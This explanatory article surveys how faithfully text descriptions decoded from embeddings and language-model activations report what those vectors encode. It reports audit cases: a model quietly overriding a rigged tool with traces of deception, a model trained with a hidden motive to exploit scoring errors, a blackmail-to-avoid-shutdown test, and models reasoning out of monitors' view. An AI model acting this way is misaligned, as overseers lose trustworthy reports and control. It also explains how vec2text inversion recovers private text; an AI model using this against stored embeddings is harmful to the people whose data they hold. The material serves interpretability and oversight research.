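# Faithfulness of text descriptions decoded from neural embeddings

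## Vectors inside a model and the descriptions decoded from them

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network uses to represent a text, an item or a state of its own processing. People cannot read these vectors, so researchers have built decoders, usually language models, that take an embedding as input and describe it in English. A description is faithful if its claims about the embedding are true and depend on the embedding. Faithfulness is hard to establish because a decoder made from a language model can write fluent, plausible English about almost any vector. The quality of the writing is therefore no evidence that the content came from the embedding.

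### Embeddings and how to compare them

Suppose a small network turns every sentence into a vector of three numbers. It might represent "The cat slept on the sofa" as a = (2, 1, 2), "A kitten dozed on the couch" as b = (1, 2, 2) and "Interest rates rose in March" as c = (2, −2, −1). Training has adjusted the network so that sentences with similar meanings get nearby vectors. What a vector represents depends mostly on its position relative to other vectors, and no single number has to mean anything by itself. Real embeddings work the same way but have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

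Researchers commonly define "near" in one of two ways. One is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a and b, the products add up to 2·1 + 1·2 + 2·2 = 8 and each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at a right angle, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors for the cat and the interest rates have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.

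Squared distance instead measures how far apart two vectors are. It is the sum of the squared differences between their matching coordinates, so for a and b it is (2−1)² + (1−2)² + (2−2)² = 2. Identical vectors score 0, and there is no upper limit.

Cosine similarity and squared distance can disagree. Doubling a gives (4, 2, 4), which points in the same direction as a and so has cosine similarity 1 with it, but lies at a squared distance of 9, farther from a than the kitten sentence is. For vectors of length 1 the disagreement disappears, because squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, rescale every vector to length 1 before decoding it, which removes any information the model stored in the vector's length.

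How a reader can check a description depends on where the embedding came from. An embedding of a whole text condenses a sentence or an article into one vector, and search engines use such vectors to find documents with related meanings. A reader can compare a description of that vector with the original text. An embedding of an item, such as a film, may not come from text. A recommender system can learn it from users' ratings alone, placing two films close together because the same people liked them. If a decoder describes such a vector as "a slow, melancholy drama", it is interpreting a pattern of ratings, and the reader has no source text to compare the description with.

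### Activations inside a language model

An activation is an embedding taken from inside a running language model. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It does this in successive steps called layers, each of which updates the vector at every token. A text of 1,000 tokens passing through 60 layers therefore produces 60,000 activations, one for each token at each layer. An activation can reflect its own token and the tokens before it, but not those after it.

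Unlike the other embeddings, activations may hold more than a summary of the text so far. They may also contain a guess about who the user is, an intermediate result in a calculation, or a word the model will write several tokens later. Researchers most want to read this additional information, but it is also the hardest for them to check because it need not appear in the text.

Older tools extract narrower information from an activation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from a weighted sum of an embedding's entries. With weights (0, 1, 1), the toy cat sentence scores 3, the kitten sentence 4 and the interest-rate sentence −3, so a threshold at zero separates the animal sentences from the financial one. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them.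 It might express a as 2·(1, 0, 1) + 1·(0, 1, 0). A researcher would then try to interpret each direction by looking at the texts where it has the largest weight.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that probes and sparse autoencoders require labelled examples or a dictionary. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A sparse autoencoder can reveal something unexpected, but only if its dictionary has an entry for it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the coverage has unpredictable gaps. Free text has no such fixed vocabulary, and anyone can read it without special training. However, the decoder that produces it is harder to control, because it is a whole language model and could draw inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes. Probes and sparse autoencoders apply simple operations to the vector, which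 presumably leaves them little room to add information.

### Who does what

The target model is the network under study. It processes a source text, and a researcher copies one of its activations as it does. The decoder receives that activation, usually with a fixed instruction and no other information about the text, and writes the description. A reader, who may be a person or another language model sorting through thousands of descriptions, then has to decide what to believe. Unlike the decoder, the reader normally has the source text.

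Researchers often make a decoder by fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model further on examples of a new task. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adds a reconstructor, a model that predicts the activation from the description alone. They then improve the decoder with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score depends on how closely the reconstructor's prediction matches the activation, and does not directly reward true descriptions.

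### A description and its claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues work through an example with Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, the AI company where the NLA work took place. The source text is "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. The model continues it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and obtained a description in five short paragraphs. These are some of its more concrete claims.

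| Claim in the description | Can the source text settle it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The text has a "Limerick/poem structure" | Yes | Right about verse, wrong about the limerick |
| The text contains "He grabbed the carrot and ate it quick" | Yes | False as a quotation, though a carrot and a grab do occur |
| The text has a header, "Foolish poetry!" | Yes | False |
| The text contains "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" | Yes | False |
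| The word before the line break is "rabbit" | Yes | False: the word is "it" |
| The verse will probably go on to a punchline about a rabbit | No | Open |

These examples are too few and too deliberately chosen to give an error rate, but they show how a description can get the subject right and the details wrong. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses the white jacket as its example of an invented detail.

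The last row shows why someone would want a description. The word "rabbit" does not occur in the source text up to the line break, so if the activation encodes it, the model had planned its rhyme a line ahead. The source text cannot confirm this. The finished couplet ends on "rabbit", which is some support, but the model could have chosen the word after the line break. The decoder could also have guessed it. A carrot and a line ending in "grab it" would suggest a rabbit to most people who know English verse, and so presumably to a decoder that had recovered only the carrot and the rhyme. Agreement with the output therefore does not show whether the decoder read a plan or made a good guess. Testing that requires intervening on the model and seeing whether its rhyme changes.

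The claim about the word before the line break is false as a statement about the text. It may still be a garbled report of what the activation encoded, if the activation did encode "rabbit" as an upcoming word and the decoder described it as a past one. A reader with only the description and the source text can't tell whether this happened.

Anthropic says that invented details about the text are easy to catch in NLA descriptions, but that the descriptions could also contain invented claims about the model's internal reasoning, which are harder to catch. Its researchers say they read the descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before they fully trust a finding.

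### Use in audits and monitoring

The question matters in practice because Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. The clearest success involved early training versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Most of the evidence for this explanation comes from those examples rather than from the descriptions that prompted the search.

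Another case shows how much interpretation a reader may have to add. The auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and fallen back on that result. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this timing to mean that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. They then traced the computation with attribution graphs, a separate technique built on sparse autoencoders, and found that the earlier answer outweighed the tool's output. The graphs support the account of where 491 came from, but the milder reading of the references to deception rests mainly on where they appeared.

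Auditors also want to know whether a model treats a safety test as a test, since its behaviour may then be a poor guide to what it does in ordinary use. In one test, the model has the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. When Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about being tested, the descriptions still included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across a wider set of tests, the researchers decoded 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions did. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, against less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The "any of 50" rule is arbitrary, so the percentages are less informative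 than the contrast between settings, and the researchers advise using them only for such comparisons.

A controlled trial gives a rough idea of how much the descriptions help. Anthropic had trained a version of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to have a hidden motive of exploiting known errors in the system that scores its answers. An automated investigator tried to discover the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned the scoring errors, while those from two-thirds of the way through named particular odd habits but not what connected them.

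An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so decoding many activations takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose which tokens to decode. In May 2026 Anthropic also ruled out using NLAs for large-scale monitoring of a model during training, because it would take too much compute.

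Interest in monitoring activations has grown since then, largely because reading what models write is becoming less effective. Most oversight of AI systems relies on that text, including the reasoning models write before an answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives examples. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the work happens in the activations, overseers need a way to inspect them.

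Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitoring, which inspects a model's activations directly, for example by decoding them into text. Monitoring is a harder use than auditing because a monitor on live traffic must quickly decide whether to raise an alarm, often with little beyond the description to go on. An auditor can take a week to check a surprising description against the training data.

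## What makes a description faithful

Researchers use "faithful" for several different properties of a description. The description may convince its readers, match the source text, or identify the right vector among many. It may also correctly describe what the vector encodes, or how the model then uses that content. A description often has some of these properties without the others, so evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the rest.

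### Plausibility

Discussions of faithfulness usually start from a distinction in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning behind a model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because the judge will take it as the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also single out systems that learn to write explanations from human examples, because this training favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. The same concern applies to decoders made from language models.

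People therefore cannot test faithfulness by reading explanations and judging how good they are, because anyone able to do that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also cannot compare explanations with the reasoning a person would consider correct, because a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly should look bad.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation's usefulness does not prove that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, although none of the explanations reflected how the model worked. Similarly, the auditing trial in which NLAs helped an investigator find a model's hidden motive shows that the descriptions contained useful information, but not that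 their individual claims were true.

Jacovi and Goldberg also think faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it explains, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a single counterexample proves little. They would rather know for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. For instance, a decoder might reliably recover the topic of a text but not its exact words.

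### Six descriptions of one activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" as an example because researchers have tested by intervention how a model completes it. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that an internal feature associated with Texas became active in Claude Haiku 3.5 before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

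Suppose, unrealistically, that a researcher knew everything about one activation from the end of this sentence. It encodes "Texas" and a tentative "Austin", and later layers use both to determine the answer. It also encodes the fact that the text mentions a city, which no later layer uses. It no longer encodes the first word of the sentence. A reconstructor has to tell this activation apart from three others, taken from versions of the sentence about Miami, Chicago and Seattle respectively. The reader has the source text. Here is how six possible descriptions would fare.

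| Description | Plausible? | True of the source text? | Picks out the vector? | True of what the vector encodes? | True of what the model does with it? | Depends on the vector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The model has identified Texas and is using it to find the capital" | Yes | Text cannot settle it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The text mentions a city" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Makes no claim; the content is unused | Yes |
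| "The text begins with 'The'" | Yes | Yes | No | No | Makes no claim | No |
| "The state is Arizona" | No | No | Yes | No | Makes no claim | Yes |
| "The model has Texas in mind because it plans to write 'Austin, Texas'" | Yes | Text cannot settle it | Yes | Yes, as regards Texas | No | Only the word "Texas" |
| "The model is leaning towards 'Austin'" | Yes | Text cannot settle it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

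The decoder and the reconstructor have come to use "Arizona" as a private code for the Dallas vector. The reconstructor can identify the vector perfectly from that word, but other readers will be misled. A reader can confirm the claim about the first word and may trust the decoder more as a result, but that claim was only a guess, based on the fact that sentences like this one usually begin with "The".

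The description that mentions "Austin" is true by luck, because the decoder recovered "Dallas" and "capital" from the vector and supplied the answer from its own knowledge. Nothing in the description is false, so checking its claims would not reveal the problem. Testing the decoder on a target model that had wrongly learned that the capital of Texas is Houston would reveal it, because the activation would encode "Houston" and the decoder would still write "Austin".

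A single verdict on a whole description can be misleading, because part of it may be right and part wrong. Šekrst and Geld distinguish an identifying clause, which picks out an internal state, from a characterizing clause, which describes what that state does. In their example, the identifying clause is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the characterizing clause is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first could be right even if the state had nothing to do with softening news. Since a reconstructor needs only enough information to find the vector, a description can be sufficient for reconstruction and still contain a false account of what the state is for.

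None of the six descriptions is complete, and a description can be true without being informative. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that whatever follows from a true claim is also true, so "The model is processing text" is true of every activation. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim is by the negative logarithm of the share of activations it is true of. In base 2, a claim true of one activation in 1,024 scores 10, and a claim true of all of them scores 0. The combined score of independent claims is the sum of their scores.

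A description can also mislead by omission. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) gives the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The label is correct but incomplete, so a reader has no reason to expect that changing the variable could affect how the model writes about men and women.

### Where the definitions conflict

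Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, applies "faithful" to single claims. A claim is faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. To test grounding, Dingeto replaces the claim with a false alternative, such as changing "Texas" to "Ohio", and checks whether the reconstruction worsens by more than a set threshold. A claim can be grounded but false, and such claims are worth examining for private codes. Dingeto's definition explicitly leaves out whether a description explains the model's later computation, so "The text mentions a city" could be faithful even if the model never uses that information.

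For Šekrst and Geld, an explanation is faithful when the role it gives to a state is the role the state actually plays in producing the output. Their definition is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's, but it applies to one internal state instead of a whole decision. The description "The text mentions a city" would not be faithful in this sense, because it gives the state no role.

Madsen and colleagues make the causal requirement numerical for attributions, which assign each part of a model a contribution to its output. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of interventions to within a set tolerance. If "Texas" contributes 3 points to the score for "Austin", removing it should lower that score by about 3. Training must also have prepared the model for that kind of intervention, since its response to a completely unfamiliar state may reveal little about how it normally works. English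 descriptions rarely include numbers, but describing the model as using Texas to find the capital still implies that replacing Texas with California will change the answer.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, are more concerned with where the content came from. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the target model's internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting the model. The idea goes back to the philosopher William Alston's work on knowledge of an agent's own states. In their example, the target model reads a text about a person named Alice, and the decoder is asked for her country of origin. The decoder might read the country from the target model's activations, or it might recover only the text about Alice and answer from its own knowledge of her. The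 answer could be the same either way, but only in the first case would it reveal anything about the target model's knowledge.

The two standards disagree about the lucky "Austin" description. It would probably pass Dingeto's test, because it is true and changing "Austin" to "Phoenix" should make the reconstruction worse, but it would fail Li and colleagues' standard, because the decoder did not get "Austin" from the target model. Dingeto's test covers only the step from the description to the rebuilt vector, so it cannot detect a lucky guess in the step from the original vector to the description.

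A faithful description is not necessarily privileged, meaning that it gives the reader information they couldn't get from the source text. A decoder that correctly reports the text's topic may be faithful to the vector, but the reader could have learned the topic from the text. Li and colleagues question whether such descriptions are useful for interpretability. Their concern seems right when the reader has the source text, but it matters less for someone who has only a stored embedding and wants to know what document it came from.

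Privileged information may also be present in the source text in principle. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that the complete input to a deterministic model constrains its activations, so they reorganize existing information without adding to it. According to Denamganaï, what activations reveal depends on what the reader already knows. A reader who knew the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, could in theory calculate every activation from the text and would learn nothing more by inspecting them. Someone who does not know the weights can learn about the model itself, including dispositions that fine-tuning has given it. Real auditors may have the weights on disk, but they cannot work out by hand what the weights do, so they are in much the same position as someone who does not know them.

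By a reasonable minimum standard, a decoder's claim is faithful if it is true of what the embedding encodes and the decoder would have written something else had that content been different. This standard also works for embeddings of films or documents, where there may be no later computation to explain. A claim about how a model uses the content needs additional evidence, normally from an intervention.

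### Content that is present but unused

The minimum standard depends on how "encodes" is defined. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) proposes a strict definition for its own subject, the direction of cause and effect. A linear probe must recover the answer that the evidence supports. It must also recover the opposite answer when a minimal change to the text reverses the direction, which rules out a probe that merely responds to the wording. Control probes of the same form must do no better than chance.

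A model may not use the information it encodes. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model sometimes chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, or 37 times the chance rate. A description decoded from these activations could be accurate if it stated that they encode the correct answer, but it would be wrong if it stated that the model was about to give that answer. A reader could easily mistake one claim for the other, since they might differ by only a few words.

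Models also differ in how much they use the information present in their activations. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that the broader category a word belongs to was linearly readable from the activations of all four models studied. In Qwen3 14B, however, changing the activations along the relevant directions often had little effect on the words the model predicted. Two Llama models scored relatively well on both readability and effect on predictions.

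A weak effect of this kind may mean that the model ignores the information or that the probe has found something else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a probe meant to detect parts of speech may respond to word frequency, which is correlated with them, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed by exploiting noise. An unsuccessful intervention therefore does not prove that a description was wrong about what the vector encodes, but it does remove the grounds for using the description to explain the model's behaviour.

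### Content that simple probes miss

A failed probe is similarly weak evidence that information is absent. Dingeto fitted probes to a model and then continued to train the model. Within 1,500 training steps the probes had fallen to near chance, but the model still held the information in a different form. Multiplying each activation by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. An old probe could therefore have contradicted a true claim.

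One response is to allow more powerful probes, but this soon makes the criterion for "encodes" too easy to meet. Suppose an activation encodes the text "17 × 23" and nothing about the product. A probe that can do arithmetic could still output 391. If that counted as encoding 391, the activation would encode everything that anyone could calculate from the text, and reading the vector would be no different from reasoning about it. Anyone who claims that an activation encodes something therefore has to specify, at least roughly, how much computation the probe may do. There is no sharp line between reading and inference, which is a problem for decoders because they are designed to be powerful probes.

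Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA may be able to use information that linear tools miss because the model stores it nonlinearly, but that some information may be impossible for a decoder to put into words. They give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability techniques can detect it. An auditor should therefore treat the absence of a claim from a description as poor evidence that the activation lacks the corresponding information.

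### Beliefs and other states without ground truth

Claims about what a model believes or intends are the hardest to test. Denamganaï sorts truths by the evidence needed to establish them. Some can be established from the source text, such as whether a user asked about trademarks. Others require the activation, and a third kind concerns the model's processing as a whole, including its plans and intentions. Only claims about the source text can be checked without access to what the model knows, but overseers are usually most interested in the other two kinds. Denamganaï connects this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check the answer independently.

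Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem when measuring test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, because they could not observe whether the model believed it was being tested. They therefore compared tests with ordinary use, steered the model towards or away from awareness, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The measurements generally moved in the expected direction, although several of the changes from rewriting were within the noise.

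Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they deny that the experiments show that this state is a belief. A state that encodes how artificial a prompt looks, or whether the prompt is formatted like a benchmark, could respond the same way. The objection is strongest against the rewritten prompts, which change both realism and style. It has less force against steering, because the researchers derived the steering vectors from two matched prompts and told the model it was being tested in only one of them. Those vectors might still encode the topic of testing rather than a belief about the present situation.

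Agreement in behaviour does not settle whether a description is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some common tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this assumption without defending it, and it is a poor fit for auditing, because a model with a hidden motive may behave exactly like a well-intentioned one until it has an opportunity to act on that motive. An explanation that was the same for both models would satisfy the assumption but miss the motive the auditor was looking for.

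### Comparison with human self-report

Psychologists have long studied a similar question about how people describe their own minds, and Šekrst and Geld draw on that work. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for reasons, people may rely on the context and on general beliefs about how decisions are made, so their explanations can be sincere and coherent but wrong.

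In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking participants to explain their choice. Many did not notice and gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. A 2006 follow-up found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices. The researchers could identify the mistaken explanations only because they had recorded each original choice. An auditor reading a description of a model's motives usually has no such record to check it against.

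Other evidence is more favourable to self-report. In 1978 Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, a comparison that cannot show what any one person had access to. In 2021 Rebouillat and colleagues studied choice blindness with a brain-computer interface and found that reports reflected both internal evidence about the decision and the feedback participants received. Misleading feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. Participants could still be highly confident in a mistaken report. A decoder might combine evidence in a similar way, relying more on its learned priors when the activation is hard to decode, but the human results do not establish that it does.

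What people are asked to report also matters. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reports of information that a person is already attending to from explanations that require further inference. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues, covering 94 studies, found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on task accuracy, but that asking people to describe or explain their thinking was associated with changes in performance. People can also correctly report what they considered but be mistaken about how it affected their decision. This resembles the difference between describing what an activation encodes and describing what the model does with it.

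Šekrst and Geld do not think the human findings transfer directly. A person thinking aloud reports on a process as it happens, while a decoder is a separate model that interprets a stored vector afterwards. They also point to a difference in track record. People are generally reliable about how things taste to them, so others will normally believe someone who says that cilantro tastes like soap. There is more room for doubt if the person adds that this is why they left the restaurant early. Decoders do not yet have a record that would justify that kind of trust for either sort of claim.

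## Decoders that write text from a vector

Most decoders learn from training examples how to describe a vector in text, while a few rely on how a language model already processes its own activations. Inversion systems, which try to recover the source text, are unusual because they can check each guess against the original embedding. A decoder's design affects which of its claims deserve trust, since a decoder trained to report a text's topic, for instance, has no training in reporting a model's plans.

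### Feeding an embedding to a language model as a word

A language model turns each token into a vector before processing it. A developer can therefore put a vector that does not correspond to any word into the prompt, provided it resembles the vectors the model normally receives. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, used this to describe the films and users of a recommender system. They trained an adapter, a small two-layer network that converts an embedding into a vector the language model can accept in place of a word. The prompt might ask for a plot summary, with the converted embedding in place of the film's title.

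The films came from MovieLens 25M, a collection of 25 million ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users. To embed each film, the researchers ran plot descriptions and reviews through a text encoder and averaged the vectors. They then gave PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, the film's title and 24 tasks, such as summarizing the plot, writing a negative review or comparing the film with another. Its answers became the training targets for a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, which received the same prompts with the embedding instead of the title. The researchers trained only the adapter for 20,000 steps, then the adapter and the language model together for another 300,000. Training did not converge when they skipped the first stage.

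They trained a separate decoder on user embeddings derived from ratings alone. For each user, PaLM 2-L received five films the user had rated highly and five rated poorly, and wrote ten bullet points about the kind of person who would have those tastes. The decoder learned to write this profile from the user's embedding.

The embedding is the only information either decoder gets about a particular film or user, so any specific detail the decoder gets right must depend on the embedding. However, PaLM 2-L wrote the film texts from the title and its own knowledge, so they may contain facts that the embedding lacks. A decoder could do well in training by identifying the film from its embedding and then recalling facts about it.

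Tennenholtz and colleagues propose two ways to check the text against the embedding. Semantic consistency is the similarity between the original embedding and a new embedding of the decoder's text, made with the same encoder. For example, the toy network embeds "The cat slept on the sofa" as (2, 1, 2). If a decoder describes that vector as "A kitten dozed on the couch", which the network embeds as (1, 2, 2), the semantic consistency is 0.89, even though the decoder has changed the cat to a kitten and the sofa to a couch. Behavioural consistency tests whether the text is useful for prediction. A separate system ranks films using only the decoder's text, and the researchers compare its ranking with users' ratings. This test suits embeddings learned from ratings.

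On films held out from training, semantic consistency ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 across the 24 tasks. Behavioural consistency, measured as a rank correlation, was at least 0.76 on all but three tasks. Those three involved comparing a film with its nearest neighbours and scored below 0.5. One hundred people also rated the texts, and their ratings did not always agree with the automatic scores. When the decoder listed similarities between two films, semantic consistency was 0.86, but raters gave the texts only 0.37 out of 1 for consistency with the plots. The task with the lowest semantic consistency, 0.77, got 0.91 from the raters. The results lack a shuffled baseline, so it is unclear how well a summary of the wrong film would have scored.

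Semantic consistency needs no source text, so the researchers could also apply it to vectors that did not belong to any real film, such as the midpoint between the vectors of two films.

### Recovering the source text

Inversion has a more definite goal than description because there is only one right answer. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) asked whether companies that store embeddings of private documents are in effect storing the documents. Their system, vec2text, consists of two small language models working with the encoder that produced the embedding.

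1. An inverter writes a first guess from the embedding. The researchers trained it on five million Wikipedia passages, cut to 32 tokens and paired with their embeddings.
2. The original encoder embeds the guess.
3. A corrector receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It then writes a new version. The researchers trained it to turn the inverter's imperfect guesses into the correct passages.
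4. The system embeds the new version and corrects it again, for up to 50 rounds. In its strongest setting it also uses beam search, which means trying several corrections in each round and keeping those with embeddings closest to the target.

With GTR-base, an openly available encoder, the first guess never matched the original text exactly, although its embedding had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the target. Generating many first guesses and choosing the closest raised the rate of exact matches to 1%. Fifty rounds of correction raised it to 40.6%, and adding beam search raised it to 92%. Most of the success therefore came from repeatedly comparing guesses with the target and revising them.

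The attacker can make this comparison by sending text to the encoder, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. Morris and colleagues argue that an attacker who reaches a cosine similarity of exactly 1 can be sure of having the original text, because two texts very rarely share an embedding. The attacker can therefore confirm a match without seeing the original or trusting the inverter.

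A near match is less informative than an exact one. On passages of about 81 tokens embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the average similarity after correction was 0.99, but only 8% of the texts were recovered exactly. The errors can matter even when the decoded text keeps the general meaning. In a test on hospital notes with invented patient names, vec2text recovered 89% of full names, but it changed "Rhona Arntson" to "Rhona Arpson".

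Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiments with the models that Morris and colleagues had released. They recovered 94% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages. For 32-token passages embedded with text-embedding-ada-002, their result was 4.8%, compared with 60.9% in the original paper. The model trained for that length was not available, so they used one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, which matched the original result on 81-token passages. They concluded that vec2text works but is sensitive to text length. Their scores were also lower than the original ones on several datasets from outside the training domain.

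Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text on two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and on GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces when counting exact matches. The table gives selected results from the three studies.

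| Year | Encoder | Source texts | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| 2023 | text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| 2023 | text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| 2025 | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 94.0% |
| 2025 | text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages, about 81 tokens | 8.1% |
| 2026 | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 60–80 characters | 9.0% |
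| 2026 | text-embedding-3-small | Wikipedia, 60–80 characters | 14.4% |
| 2026 | text-embedding-3-small | General instructions, 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
| 2026 | text-embedding-3-small | Health-related instructions, 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| 2026 | mistral-embed | Health-related instructions, 60–80 characters | 31.6% |

GTR-base gave 92% in 2023 but only 9% on Wikipedia text in 2026. The encoder is the same, so the drop must come from the way the test was set up, and the lower rates in 2026 are not evidence that newer encoders are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction, did not use beam search across versions, and trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens. In their tests, text-embedding-3-small, a newer encoder, had the highest exact recovery in every category. They trained each system only once, so small differences between encoders may be noise.

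Seputis and colleagues did not include a shuffled baseline, which matters more for their similarity scores than for exact matches. All three encoders scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity of meaning on prose, but generic text on the right kind of subject might also score well. A decoder is unlikely to guess a whole sentence exactly without information from the embedding. Passwords provide a further test, since they often have little to do with ordinary English. The researchers recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones from text-embedding-ada-002, but none from GTR-base.

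Recovering a text's exact wording also depends on fine detail in the vector. When Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to eight-bit numbers, the overlap between recovered and original wording on one dataset fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on a 100-point scale, while search quality did not change. An embedding can therefore lose much of the information needed to recover a text's wording and still place the text near related ones.

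Vec2text's check does not work for descriptions of activations. Running the sentence "The model plans to end the line with 'rabbit'" through the target model would produce activations for that sentence, not for the poem it describes. Natural language autoencoders use a reconstructor instead, but it is a learned model and can also make mistakes.

### Putting an activation into another prompt

Some methods need no trained decoder, because an activation is already a vector that the target model can process. The simplest is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To predict the next token, a language model multiplies the last layer's activation by a fixed table of numbers, giving a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operation to an activation from an earlier layer,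 as if that layer were the last.

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, which the table represents as "cat" = (1, 0, 1), "dog" = (0, 1, 0) and "rate" = (1, −1, 0). The activation (2, 1, 2) gives them scores of 4, 1 and 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The output is a ranking of single tokens rather than a description. The ranking tends to be poor in early layers, where the model does not yet represent its next word in this form. A later version, the tuned lens, first applies a correction learned for each layer.

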